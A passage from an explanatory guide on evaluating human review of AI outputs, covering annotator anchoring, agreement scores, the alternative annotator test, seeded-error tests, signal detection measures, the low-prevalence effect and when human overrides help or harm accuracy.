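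Reviewers in this experiment had to delete a symbol from each line they approved, a rule meant to prevent passive approval. Anchoring still occurred, which is another reason to doubt that an extra click makes people check properly.

In a more recent study, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 annotators mark where events began and ended in videos and label them, for instance as "normal" or "abnormal." Across 180 sessions, the annotators worked both with and without a model's first draft. The draft reduced the average time by 23 percent and made the annotators more consistent with each other. But their work came no closer to a human consensus, with a chance-corrected similarity of about 0.64 in both conditions.

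Gutiérrez and colleagues take this to mean that the drafts mainly standardized where events began and ended, without moving the labels away from what people would have chosen. That is a good result for a team that wants to save time, but a team that measured quality by agreement between annotators would have reported an improvement that the comparison with the consensus does not support. In a pilot this small, a moderate change in either direction could also have gone unnoticed.

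### When suggestions improve the labels

A German experiment found that label suggestions increased both agreement and accuracy. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 social science students whether tweets supported, opposed or only mentioned the government's pandemic measures, or were unrelated to them. One group of seven worked without suggestions. A second saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labeled tweets. The third also saw suggestions, but the researchers retrained the model on each student's own labels during the second half of the task. To measure accuracy, they mixed in 60 of the expert-labeled tweets.

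| Group | Fleiss' kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0.48 | 71% |
| Suggestions from a fixed model | 0.78 | 91% |
| Suggestions from a retrained model | 0.65 | 83% |

This is weak evidence against the warnings above, because the 60 test tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to train the model. Its suggestions for them were therefore right 97 percent of the time in the second group and 94 percent in the third. A student who accepted every suggestion would have done better than the students who thought about them. The test shows that good suggestions help inexperienced annotators, but it included only about two to four wrong suggestions, too few to show much about whether annotators notice bad ones.

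The experts reached a kappa of only 0.54 on the 200 tweets. When novices agree with each other much more than the experts who wrote the guidelines did, they have probably followed the same source.

There is better evidence that the students kept thinking for themselves. They accepted only about 70 percent of the suggestions, and this share did not increase from the first round to the second. They also corrected many obvious mistakes, such as when the AI labeled a tweet about a model's protective suit as a comment on government policy. The AI had been right on 68 percent of the expert-labeled tweets held out of its training, so students who were checking its suggestions could plausibly accept about 70 percent of them. But an acceptance rate does not show whether they rejected the right ones.

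Beck, Lee and colleagues removed one student who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost everything. This makes sense for a dataset, but the results then omit the clearest case of uncritical acceptance, which a review manager needs to detect. In an ordinary review, that student's labels would stay in and raise the model's measured accuracy.

The German and American results do not contradict each other, since suggestions pulled people's labels toward the model's in both.

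### Disagreement that is not an error

Low agreement can be misleading too, because annotators can differ without being careless. Researchers use the term *human label variation* for differences that arise because an item is ambiguous or has more than one reasonable interpretation.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) asked five annotators whether the first sentence in each of 225 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators also explained each answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. All five agreed on only 105 pairs. The study used pairs whose labels were likely to change, so unanimous agreement would be more common in an ordinary sample.

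The annotators who disagreed were not simply guessing. Their average confidence was 4.7 when they split three to two, compared with 5.4 when all five agreed. Seeing more evidence did not resolve their disagreements either. When the same people later judged the second sentence against the photograph that the first one described, disagreement fell for 63 items but rose for 85, and the average change was not statistically significant. A photograph resolves some uncertainties but introduces others, such as whether the people in it are really enjoying themselves.

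Matching labels can also hide different reasons. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations. In each pair, one person explained their label for the text and their label for the photograph. In 157 pairs, the person kept the same label for a different reason. This matters if someone has to defend the label later. Two caseworkers may both refuse a benefits claim, one because the income is too high and the other because a form is missing, but only the missing form is easy for the applicant to fix.

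Variation among annotators limits the score that even an excellent model can reach. On the 225 sentence pairs, a model that always gave the annotators' most common label would match a randomly chosen annotator only 84 percent of the time. It would not be useful to count the other 16 percent of labels as errors, and a team that tried to eliminate them would be training the model to imitate one person.

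To find out why two reviewers disagree, a team can ask each to write down their reasons before seeing the other's. Suppose an insurance policy covers "sudden" damage and a pipe has leaked for three days. If one reviewer overlooked the plumber's report, the disagreement came from an error, and they will probably change their answer once they read it. If both read the report but interpret "sudden" differently, the instructions need a definition. If no definition can settle the question, as with whether a comment is offensive, the organization has to either decide whose judgment to use as the label of record or keep all the answers.

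Showing everyone the model's answer would raise agreement, but the ambiguous cases would then follow the model's interpretation without anyone having chosen it. Schroeder and colleagues raise this concern about the theme "health education and support," where GPT-4's agreement score against unassisted people was only 0.20. The model may have applied a different meaning of the theme, and annotators who saw its suggestions then moved toward that meaning.

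### Agreement as a pass mark

Some teams compare a model's labels with people's on a sample of items and, if the agreement score is high enough, accept the model's remaining labels without review.

In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) studied 265 requests that programmers had made to ChatGPT. They wanted to score each request from 0 to 2 on three qualities: how much context it gave, how specific it was, and whether it included a way to verify the answer. Two researchers scored 80 of the requests without seeing ChatGPT's scores, then settled their differences. The team compared ChatGPT's scores with this consensus separately for four kinds of outcome, using a weighted kappa of about 0.40 as the benchmark.

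| | Code used (27 requests) | Code not used (16) | No code produced (24) | Project change rejected or abandoned (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Specificity | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.44, accepted | 0.58, accepted |
| Verification | 0.07 | 0.67, accepted | −0.08 | −0.02 |

The team let the model score only three of the twelve combinations, which is more careful than applying a single pass mark. The model's kappa for specificity was 0.43 over all 80 requests, which would have passed, but its scores were almost unrelated to the human scores when programmers had used the code. The team also rejected the model's context scores, despite three kappas above 0.40, because the scores were consistently too low. They were off by an average of 0.45 points on the three-point scale, and kappa alone would not have shown the direction of the error.

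But the samples are too small for the pass mark to mean much. With 13 requests, a 95 percent confidence interval could easily extend 0.4 in either direction, so the true value behind a kappa of 0.58 might be well below the benchmark. Testing twelve combinations also increases the chance that some pass by luck. Sserunjogi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are imprecise and call the policy a recommendation, not a strict rule.

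One of the accepted combinations has a more basic problem. When the two researchers rated the specificity of requests behind rejected or abandoned changes, their kappa before discussion was −0.573, so they agreed much less often than chance would predict. The model passed because it matched the consensus they later negotiated. That consensus may be sensible, but two people who disagree this much do not yet understand the scale the same way, and another pair might have negotiated a different one. A team should check whether people agree with each other before it uses their labels to test a model. The damage here is limited because the study's main analyses leave those requests out.

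### A check by one person

Many studies compare a model's labels with those of a single person. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used a language model to sort about 2.4 million chatbot responses into six types. One person then labeled 105 responses without seeing the model's labels. The person and the model agreed on 72 (68.6 percent), with a kappa of 0.564.

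On the Landis and Koch scale, this is "moderate" agreement, and it would pass a threshold of 0.40. But this is an average, and agreement varies widely between the types.

| Type, according to the person | Responses | Model gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarifying question | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help, such as a harmless alternative | 27 | 5 |
| Treating outside text as data, not instructions | 4 | 0 |
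| Following higher-priority instructions | 0 | n/a |

Agreement was 91 percent for the first three types but only 19 percent for safe help, so a study that relied on the overall score could badly miscount safe-help responses. A pass mark should apply separately to each label that matters, with enough examples of each.

The table also does not show whether the person or the model was right. Gupta and Tanwisuth later used an AI to help examine the disagreements and concluded that both the person and the model had sometimes misapplied the instructions. In seven of the 22 disputed safe-help cases, for example, the response contained no visible refusal or limit, so the instructions did not support the person's label. They therefore describe the 68.6 percent as agreement with one rater, not as the model's accuracy. With a second independent rater, they could have seen whether people agree on what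 safe help is.

They also had the same model label each response three times with differently worded instructions. These labels agreed more closely, with an average kappa of 0.747. But a model that misunderstands safe help may do so in the same way each time, so agreement between its labels shows that it is consistent but doesn't provide an independent check.

The running example shows why a fixed pass mark is unreliable even with blind labels. Suppose a team requires 80 percent agreement with one reviewer. The model, which is right 90 percent of the time, scores 74 percent and fails. A worse model that made the same mistakes as the reviewer would score 100 percent. The 74 percent is more impressive beside the 68 percent agreement between two reviewers, because the model matches a reviewer more often than another reviewer does.

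### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. It is meant for tasks without known correct answers, and it compares the model with each person by how well they match everyone else. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the model labels the same items. For the result to be meaningful, the people should work blind.
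2. Leave out the first person. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
3. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both. These two frequencies are the *advantage probabilities*.
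4. Test whether the model's advantage probability is significantly higher than the person's minus a margin. The margin allows the model to be somewhat worse because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

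Suppose three reviewers from the running example label 100 questions blind. The test leaves one reviewer out and compares both that person and the model with the other two. On average, the model matches the other two at least as well as the person does on 94.2 percent of questions, and the person matches them at least as well as the model does on 88.2 percent. Both figures are high because the person and the model tie on most questions. With its 6-point lead, the model would normally pass with any of the three margins. Without a margin, it would often fail, because a lead of that size on 100 questions could be due to chance. Passing therefore means that the model is probably not much worse than a person, but it does not prove that the model is better.

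The researchers applied the test to six now-outdated models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Whether a model passed often depended on the question. For example, all the models that could process images passed on the colors of skin lesions but had difficulty with the lesions' shape.

The results also show that passing the test doesn't depend on reaching a fixed level of agreement. In a task with 16 possible relationships between words, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38 percent of the time but still passed, because people also disagreed often. It failed in a comparison of chatbot conversations, although it matched the majority 68 percent of the time.

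### What passing the test allows

The margins are more generous than they look. In the running example, the difference between the two advantage probabilities is only 0.6 times the difference in accuracy, because ties hide many of the model's mistakes. With a margin of 0.2, a model that is right 70 percent of the time would usually pass a test with 100 questions, even though each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time. With several thousand questions, even a model answering at random would be likely to pass. Anyone who uses the test for yes/no labels should choose a smaller margin and work out which models it would let through.

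*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer method from a team that includes the original's three researchers, uses a different margin. It repeatedly draws random samples of the items with three human labels for each, calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and calculates alpha again. By default, the model passes if the test shows with statistical confidence that the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10 percent.

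The table shows how accurate a model would have to be to pass each test in the running example, given a very large sample:

| Test | Minimum accuracy of the model |
|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test, margin of 0.2 | 47% |
| Alternative annotator test, margin of 0.1 | 63% |
| AltRA-Test, default margin | 72% |

Omar and colleagues also designed the new test for projects in which different people label different items, as in 11 of their 20 datasets. The older test's original formulas don't require the same people to label every item, although Omar and colleagues write that the test does. Calderon and colleagues applied those formulas to a dataset labeled by 13 people, with about two people per item on average. But the older test still requires a record of who gave each label, and each person must have labeled enough items.

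With a standard prompt, models passed the new test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35 percent. Using the best of five prompting methods for each model raised the pass rate to 47 percent. The second figure is probably too optimistic, because trying several methods on the same data gives a model more chances to pass by luck. A team that tries several prompts should choose one using some of its items and run the test on others.

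Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement between people is at least 0.2, because below that there is hardly any shared judgment for a model to preserve. This rule would have excluded the specificity scores with a human kappa of −0.573 before any model was tested.

Both tests treat the group's judgment as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the best possible model under their test always gives the majority's label. If most claims reviewers misread the same clause, a model that misreads it too will therefore do better than one that reads it correctly. A model can also pass while consistently contradicting a minority whose view matters, such as the few annotators who belong to the group an insulting comment targets. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group in such cases.

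Rare labels cause the same problem here as in agreement between reviewers, because when fraud is rare, a model that never reports it could still match people on nearly every claim. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, but no formula can make up for having only a few examples of the rare label.

A model that passes the test can reasonably replace one annotator on items like those in the sample. But the test compares the model with people who label items from scratch, so it cannot show whether someone reviewing the model's answers will notice the wrong ones.

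## Testing whether reviewers catch errors and whether review improves the result

Neither an agreement score nor a review log shows how many wrong outputs got past reviewers. To find out, a team has to plant errors in the queue or work out the right answers afterwards. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and testing people at work, which takes a lot of resources. Planting errors is one of the less resource-intensive tests because the team knows the right answers in advance.

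### Running a seeded-error test

1. Collect realistic errors. The best ones are wrong answers that the model really gave and that came to light through appeals, audits or blind labeling. If there are too few, alter some correct outputs and change the model's stated reasons to match.
2. Collect some outputs known to be right. Without them, a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.
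3. Mix both into the ordinary queue at a low rate, spread over several weeks and all shifts.
4. Keep reviewers from recognizing them. Test items need the same format, dates and case numbers as real ones, and no reviewer should see the same item twice. Reviewers can know that the queue contains test items, but not which ones.
5. Count the catches and the false rejections. Record the type of each error and whether the reviewer replaced it with the right label.
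6. Remove the seeds before anyone uses the labels. Keep a list of them where reviewers cannot see it, and block them from the start so that none can trigger a letter, a payment or a treatment. Take them out of the override statistics and any training data too. Where a leaked seed could injure someone, run the test on closed cases in a copy of the system.

Errors that reviewers caught in the past are probably too easy to use as seeds. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI systems that do research, points out that when a model learns from work that people have supervised, its remaining errors will resemble those that people do not spot. A test made of obvious mistakes would therefore overstate reviewers' catch rate.

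The planted errors should also include omissions, such as a letter that leaves out the deadline for an appeal. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The physicians did about equally badly with omissions and false statements.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. They caught more of the errors where the AI had reported something that was not there (51 percent) than of those where it had missed something (40 percent). The experts rated how far they agreed with each assessment, and the researchers counted a rating of 2 or lower as an objection. A higher cut-off would have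 produced more catches and more false alarms.

The experts could also revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They revised 21 percent of them when the AI was wrong and 17 percent when it was right. From the revisions alone, it would have been hard to tell that the experts could distinguish good assessments from bad ones. An expert who spotted the AI's error may well have been right to leave their own rating unchanged, so a test has to record what reviewers think of the output as well as what they change.

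### How many seeds to use

Suppose a team places 60 seeded errors in the queue from the running example and the reviewer catches 15. The measured catch rate is 25 percent, close to the true 24 percent, but the team does not know the true rate. The *Wilson interval* gives a range for it. If p is the share caught, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, then:

center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.265

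half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.107

The interval therefore runs from 16 to 37 percent, which is wide but still rules out a reviewer who catches half of the errors. With 240 seeds and the same catch rate, the interval would be 20 to 31 percent.

The Wilson interval is better than the simpler textbook formula when there are few seeds or the rate is near 0 or 100 percent. If a reviewer catches none of 20 seeds, the simpler formula gives an interval from 0 to 0 percent, which wrongly implies that the reviewer is certain never to catch anything. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16 percent.

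Sixty seeded errors are far too few to rank reviewers. If six people each receive ten, one may catch one and another four. The intervals for their catch rates are roughly 2 to 40 percent and 17 to 69 percent, so the difference could easily be luck. Disciplining the first reviewer on this evidence would probably punish them for drawing harder items.

### Why the override rate misleads

The table compares the reviewer from the running example when working blind and when shown the model's answers. A blind label that differs from the model's answer counts as a rejection.

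| | Blind | Model's answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 100) | 80 | 24 |
| Right answers rejected (of 900) | 180 | 54 |
| Override rate | 26% | 7.8% |
| Share of overrides that spoil a right answer | 69% | 69% |

With the answers visible, the reviewer overrides 7.8 percent of them but misses 76 of the model's 100 errors, and 69 percent of the overrides turn a right answer into a wrong one. The final labels are 87 percent right, whereas the model alone would have been 90 percent right. A manager who only compared the override rate with the model's 10 percent error rate could easily conclude that the reviewer finds most of the errors.

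Another reviewer could reach the same 7.8 percent by catching 78 errors and spoiling nothing. The override rate combines two unknown quantities:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false rejection rate

For the same reason, a falling override rate is hard to interpret. The model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking.

A seeded test lets a team use the formula in reverse to estimate how often the model is wrong. With a catch rate of 24 percent and a false rejection rate of 6 percent, an override rate of 7.8 percent implies an error rate of (7.8 − 6) / (24 − 6), or 10 percent. But the estimate depends on how accurately the seeded test measures those two rates. If the catch rate could be from 16 to 37 percent, the error rate could be from about 6 to 18 percent, even if the team knew the false rejection rate exactly.

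To find out whether review improves the labels, the team needs reference answers only for the outputs that the reviewer changed, because the others are the same with or without review. Here that means 78 items instead of 1,000. An expert who does not know which answer came from the model would find that 24 changes were right and 54 were wrong, a net loss of 30 right answers. The 95 percent interval for the loss is about 13 to 47, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This check does not give the catch rate, because it leaves out the errors that the reviewer kept.

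### Sensitivity and criterion

Reviewers can miss errors because they cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, or because they are reluctant to reject anything. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes these two causes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how well people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. For unfair outputs, someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which ones the reviewer should have caught. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies the theory to two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted.

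The theory assumes that the reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about every output, and more on average about wrong ones. *Sensitivity* (d′) is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and right outputs, measured in standard deviations. If it is 0, the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The *criterion* (c) is how suspicious an output must seem before the reviewer rejects it. A criterion of 0 is midway between the two averages, and a positive one means the reviewer leans toward accepting.

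Both are calculated from the catch rate and the false rejection rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0.

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

For the blind reviewer, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so sensitivity is 1.68 and the criterion is 0. When the reviewer can see the model's answers, z(0.24) is −0.706 and z(0.06) is −1.555, so sensitivity falls to 0.85 and the criterion rises to 1.13. The reviewer is now less able to distinguish wrong answers from right ones and much less willing to reject either.

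If reviewers had only become more reluctant to reject answers, and had kept their original sensitivity of 1.68, they would have caught 55 percent of the wrong answers, rather than 24 percent, while rejecting only 6 percent of the right ones.

The reviewer's sensitivity is still 1.68 on the 300 answers they examine. The overall figure drops to 0.85 because they never look at the other 700, not because their judgment got worse. A manager who saw only the overall figure might order more training in the subject, which would do little to catch errors in the answers the reviewer never opens.

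Reluctance to reject answers is not always a mistake. When nine answers out of ten are right, a reviewer who wants as many right answers as possible should reject an answer only on strong evidence. For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.68, the best criterion would be 1.31. Out of 1,000 answers, they would catch only 32 of the 100 errors but spoil just 14 right answers, leaving 918 right, compared with 800 at a criterion of 0. A criterion of 0 would be best only if a missed error did nine times as much harm as a spoiled right answer.

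These formulas fail if a reviewer catches all of the seeds or none, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to replace a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items. A reviewer who caught 20 seeds out of 20 would then have a rate of 97.5 percent.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this in a laboratory version of tasks such as finding knives in luggage. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

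The effect seems to come mainly from a shift in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not change significantly. Professional searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. There is little doubt that the criterion rises, but the size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

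Checking insurance claims is different from searching an image for a knife, so the percentages do not carry over, but a similar problem can affect a team's seeded test. If half of the test items are wrong, reviewers will probably reject more readily than they do in their daily work, and the measured catch rate will be too high.

Voting does not always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's labels usually reduced both misses and false alarms, but it did not reduce misses when only 10 percent of the images contained a target. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets at that rate, and a majority vote can then miss even more. For instance, if five reviewers each independently miss 60 percent of errors, their majority vote will miss 68 percent.

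Seeded errors can also change the behavior they are supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. In the main task, a T appeared in 10 percent of 250 displays, and students received no feedback. The researchers tested two ways of adding 50 displays with feedback. In one, all 50 contained a T and were scattered through the task. In the other, half contained a T and the 50 came in a single block. Both improved detection of the Ts in the main task, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

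Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback. The benefit was also mostly limited to targets that resembled the seeded ones. In a claims office, seeds with wrong dates might therefore make reviewers better at finding wrong dates but no better at finding misread clauses.

The scattered version raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 percent, a much larger increase than most offices would create by seeding errors. If a model were wrong 10 percent of the time, adding 60 seeded errors to 3,000 ordinary outputs would raise the share of errors to about 12 percent. A seeded test departs further from normal conditions when the model is more accurate. If the model were wrong only 1 percent of the time, the same 60 seeds would nearly triple the share of errors, to 2.9 percent.

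One solution is to seed errors continuously. Airport security does this with *threat image projection*, which inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have found a test image, and in the United States those whose monthly performance falls below a standard must take remedial training. The rate is then measured under normal working conditions, and any increase in alertness lasts as long as the seeding continues.

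That increase is uncertain. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback succeeded, and these also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

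Feedback on the real items could make reviewers accept more errors. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward accepting when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was wrong, which may teach people to expect no errors. Feedback on seeds avoids this problem, but it shows reviewers what the seeds look like.

An overall catch rate can also hide differences between types of error. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. A team should therefore report the catch rate for each serious type of error, even if it has to seed the rare types more often than they naturally occur.

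### When overriding the model pays

A reviewer whose changes reduce accuracy may still be worth having if the errors they catch are worse than the ones they introduce. The break-even point is simple to calculate:

break-even cost ratio = right answers spoiled / wrong answers caught = 54 / 24 = 2.25

Letting this reviewer overwrite the model is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a right answer made wrong, before counting the reviewer's time. The ratio is the same for the blind reviewer (180 / 80), because skipping 70 percent of the answers reduces both numbers by the same proportion.

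The ratio rises quickly as models improve. If the model were right 99 percent of the time and the reviewer's two rates stayed the same, the ratio would be about 25. An organization that switches to a better model should recalculate the ratio, because review that used to improve the results may now make them worse.

It is easy to misapply the rule to yes/no questions. A missed error and a spoiled right answer both leave a wrong answer on record, so the costs differ only if one wrong answer is worse than the other. Suppose the model reads scans and wrongly clearing a sick patient is five times as bad as a false alarm. The two kinds of output then need separate calculations:

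| Model's output | Effect of the reviewer's changes | Harm prevented | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No disease" (500 scans) | 12 sick patients found, 27 false alarms added | 60 | 27 |
| "Disease" (500 scans) | 12 false alarms removed, 27 sick patients cleared | 12 | 135 |

The reviewer should be able to overrule "no disease" but not "disease." In this example, letting them overrule both does more harm than good, however the two kinds of error are weighted against each other.

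In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, described below, radiologists' treatment decisions implied that, at the median, they considered a false negative about twice as bad as a false positive. At that ratio, the reviewer in the table should not overrule either kind of output, although the margin is narrow for "no disease."

The calculation changes if a rejected output goes to a colleague instead of being replaced. Wrongly rejecting a correct answer then takes a few minutes of the colleague's time, unless the colleague also gets it wrong. Most organizations could easily justify treating a missed error as 2.25 times as bad as that.

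### Settling the blind disagreements

The 260 questions on which the blind reviewer and the model disagree include 80 of the model's 100 errors. They are a good place to look for errors because the model is wrong on about 31 percent of them, compared with 10 percent of the whole queue.

An adjudicator who is right 95 percent of the time would bring the total to 967 right answers, compared with 928 for the adjudicator in the earlier comparison of arrangements, who was right 80 percent of the time. The adjudicator has to be right on more than 69 percent of the disagreements to improve on the model alone. This may be harder than it sounds, because the questions on which a person and a model disagree are probably more difficult than average.

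Letting the reviewer see the model's answers and adjudicating only the 78 overrides takes less work. With the 80 percent adjudicator, this gives about 908 right answers from 378 human judgments, compared with 928 from 1,260. Adjudicating the overrides turns a harmful review into a slightly useful one. But 76 of the errors never reach the adjudicator, compared with 20 when the reviewer works blind, so this is a poor choice where a missed error is dangerous.

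A team that cannot label everything blind can start with a random sample. In a sample of 200 questions, it should expect about 52 disagreements and 16 errors. These errors are also good ones to plant in tests of reviewers, because a reviewer who had seen the model's answer would have accepted many of them. They don't include errors that both the model and people make, which only outside evidence, such as a biopsy or a successful appeal, can reveal.

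### Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

In the running example, the reviewer alone is right 80 percent of the time, the model alone 90 percent, and the two together 87 percent. A company that compared the combined result only with unaided reviewers would call this a success, even though the model is more accurate on its own.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 published experiments that had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.39).

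The outcome depended heavily on who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three-way results from a single earlier study, which used the same procedure for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
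| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain the bird result, where people and the AI together do far better than either alone, but it remains a hypothesis.

The finding is relevant to review because in more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results varied enormously, so the average doesn't show that review usually fails and is a poor guide to any particular office. Picking the better of the person and the AI after seeing the results also sets a slightly unfair standard, since an organization has to choose in advance and luck can make either look better than it is. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. AI systems have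 improved greatly since then, so there are probably more tasks now where the AI is better alone and adding a person lowers accuracy.

The analysis also separated decisions, which involve choosing among fixed options, from creative tasks, which involve making something such as a text or an image. On decisions, combinations of a human and an AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.27). On creative tasks they did slightly better (0.19), but this gain was not statistically significant and was based on only 34 results. Most of the reviews described so far are decisions.

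### Radiologists with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined why combining human and AI judgments can fail even when both contain useful information. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The reference answer was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

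The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Showing the radiologists its estimates moved their own about 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent. The radiologists therefore had information that the AI lacked, and an ideal combination of the two would have outperformed the AI alone.

The average effect was zero because the AI's estimates improved radiologists' performance in some cases and worsened it in others. The estimates helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also worsened the performance of radiologists who would otherwise have been confident that nothing was wrong.

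Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fits their behavior, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, while an ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1. Second, they treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow may count the AI's estimate of 40 percent as further evidence, even though the estimate is based on the same shadow. The Danish physicians described earlier made a similar mistake when they counted a urine test twice.

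The radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight overall, but it still led them to wrong conclusions in some cases, so the problem is not simply that reviewers trust AI too much. Telling them to trust it more or less would not fix the double counting.

The researchers then calculated who should decide each case. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide alone when it is confident. If a missed diagnosis is considered serious enough, radiologists should be involved in 51 percent of cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's estimate. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, this division of cases would reduce diagnostic errors, weighted by their seriousness, and save about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

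This division of labor is a calculation from experimental data and was not tested in a hospital as part of the study. Radiologists who received only the uncertain cases might read them differently. The reference answers were also expert opinions, although the main results held when those answers were constructed in several other ways. The AI was an image classifier that produced probabilities, so the same division may not suit a language model that writes out its reasons.

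It would also be hard to identify in advance which radiologists would benefit from AI. In the experiment, 48 percent became more accurate with it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues, in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. They also cite a 2026 study by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. A team could measure how realistic its reviewers' views are by asking them to estimate their own catch rate before showing them the result of the seeded test.

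## Judging human review in daily use and under the law

Regulators, journalists and people who have lost a claim usually have to judge an organization's review from its records, such as time stamps, decisions, written reasons and staffing, because they can't plant errors in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. These records can rarely prove that someone checked an item, though they can sometimes prove that nobody could have checked it.

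### Signs of rubber-stamping

| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Much less time per item than a check needs | The reviewer did not read the evidence in that time | That slower reviewers examined anything, or that the label is wrong |
| More items than the working hours allow | Some items went unexamined | Which ones |
| Almost no overrides | Reviewers miss most errors, if the model is wrong much more often than they overrule it | Anything about the reviewers, if the model is nearly always right |
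| The same written reason for many items | The reviewer did not write a reason for each case | That the reviewer did not think; careful people also use templates |
| Evidence missing from the reviewer's screen | The reviewer had no way to check what it would have shown | That reviewers use the evidence when they have it |
| No power to refuse, or a penalty for refusing | Approval is not a free decision | That reviewers who have the power use it |

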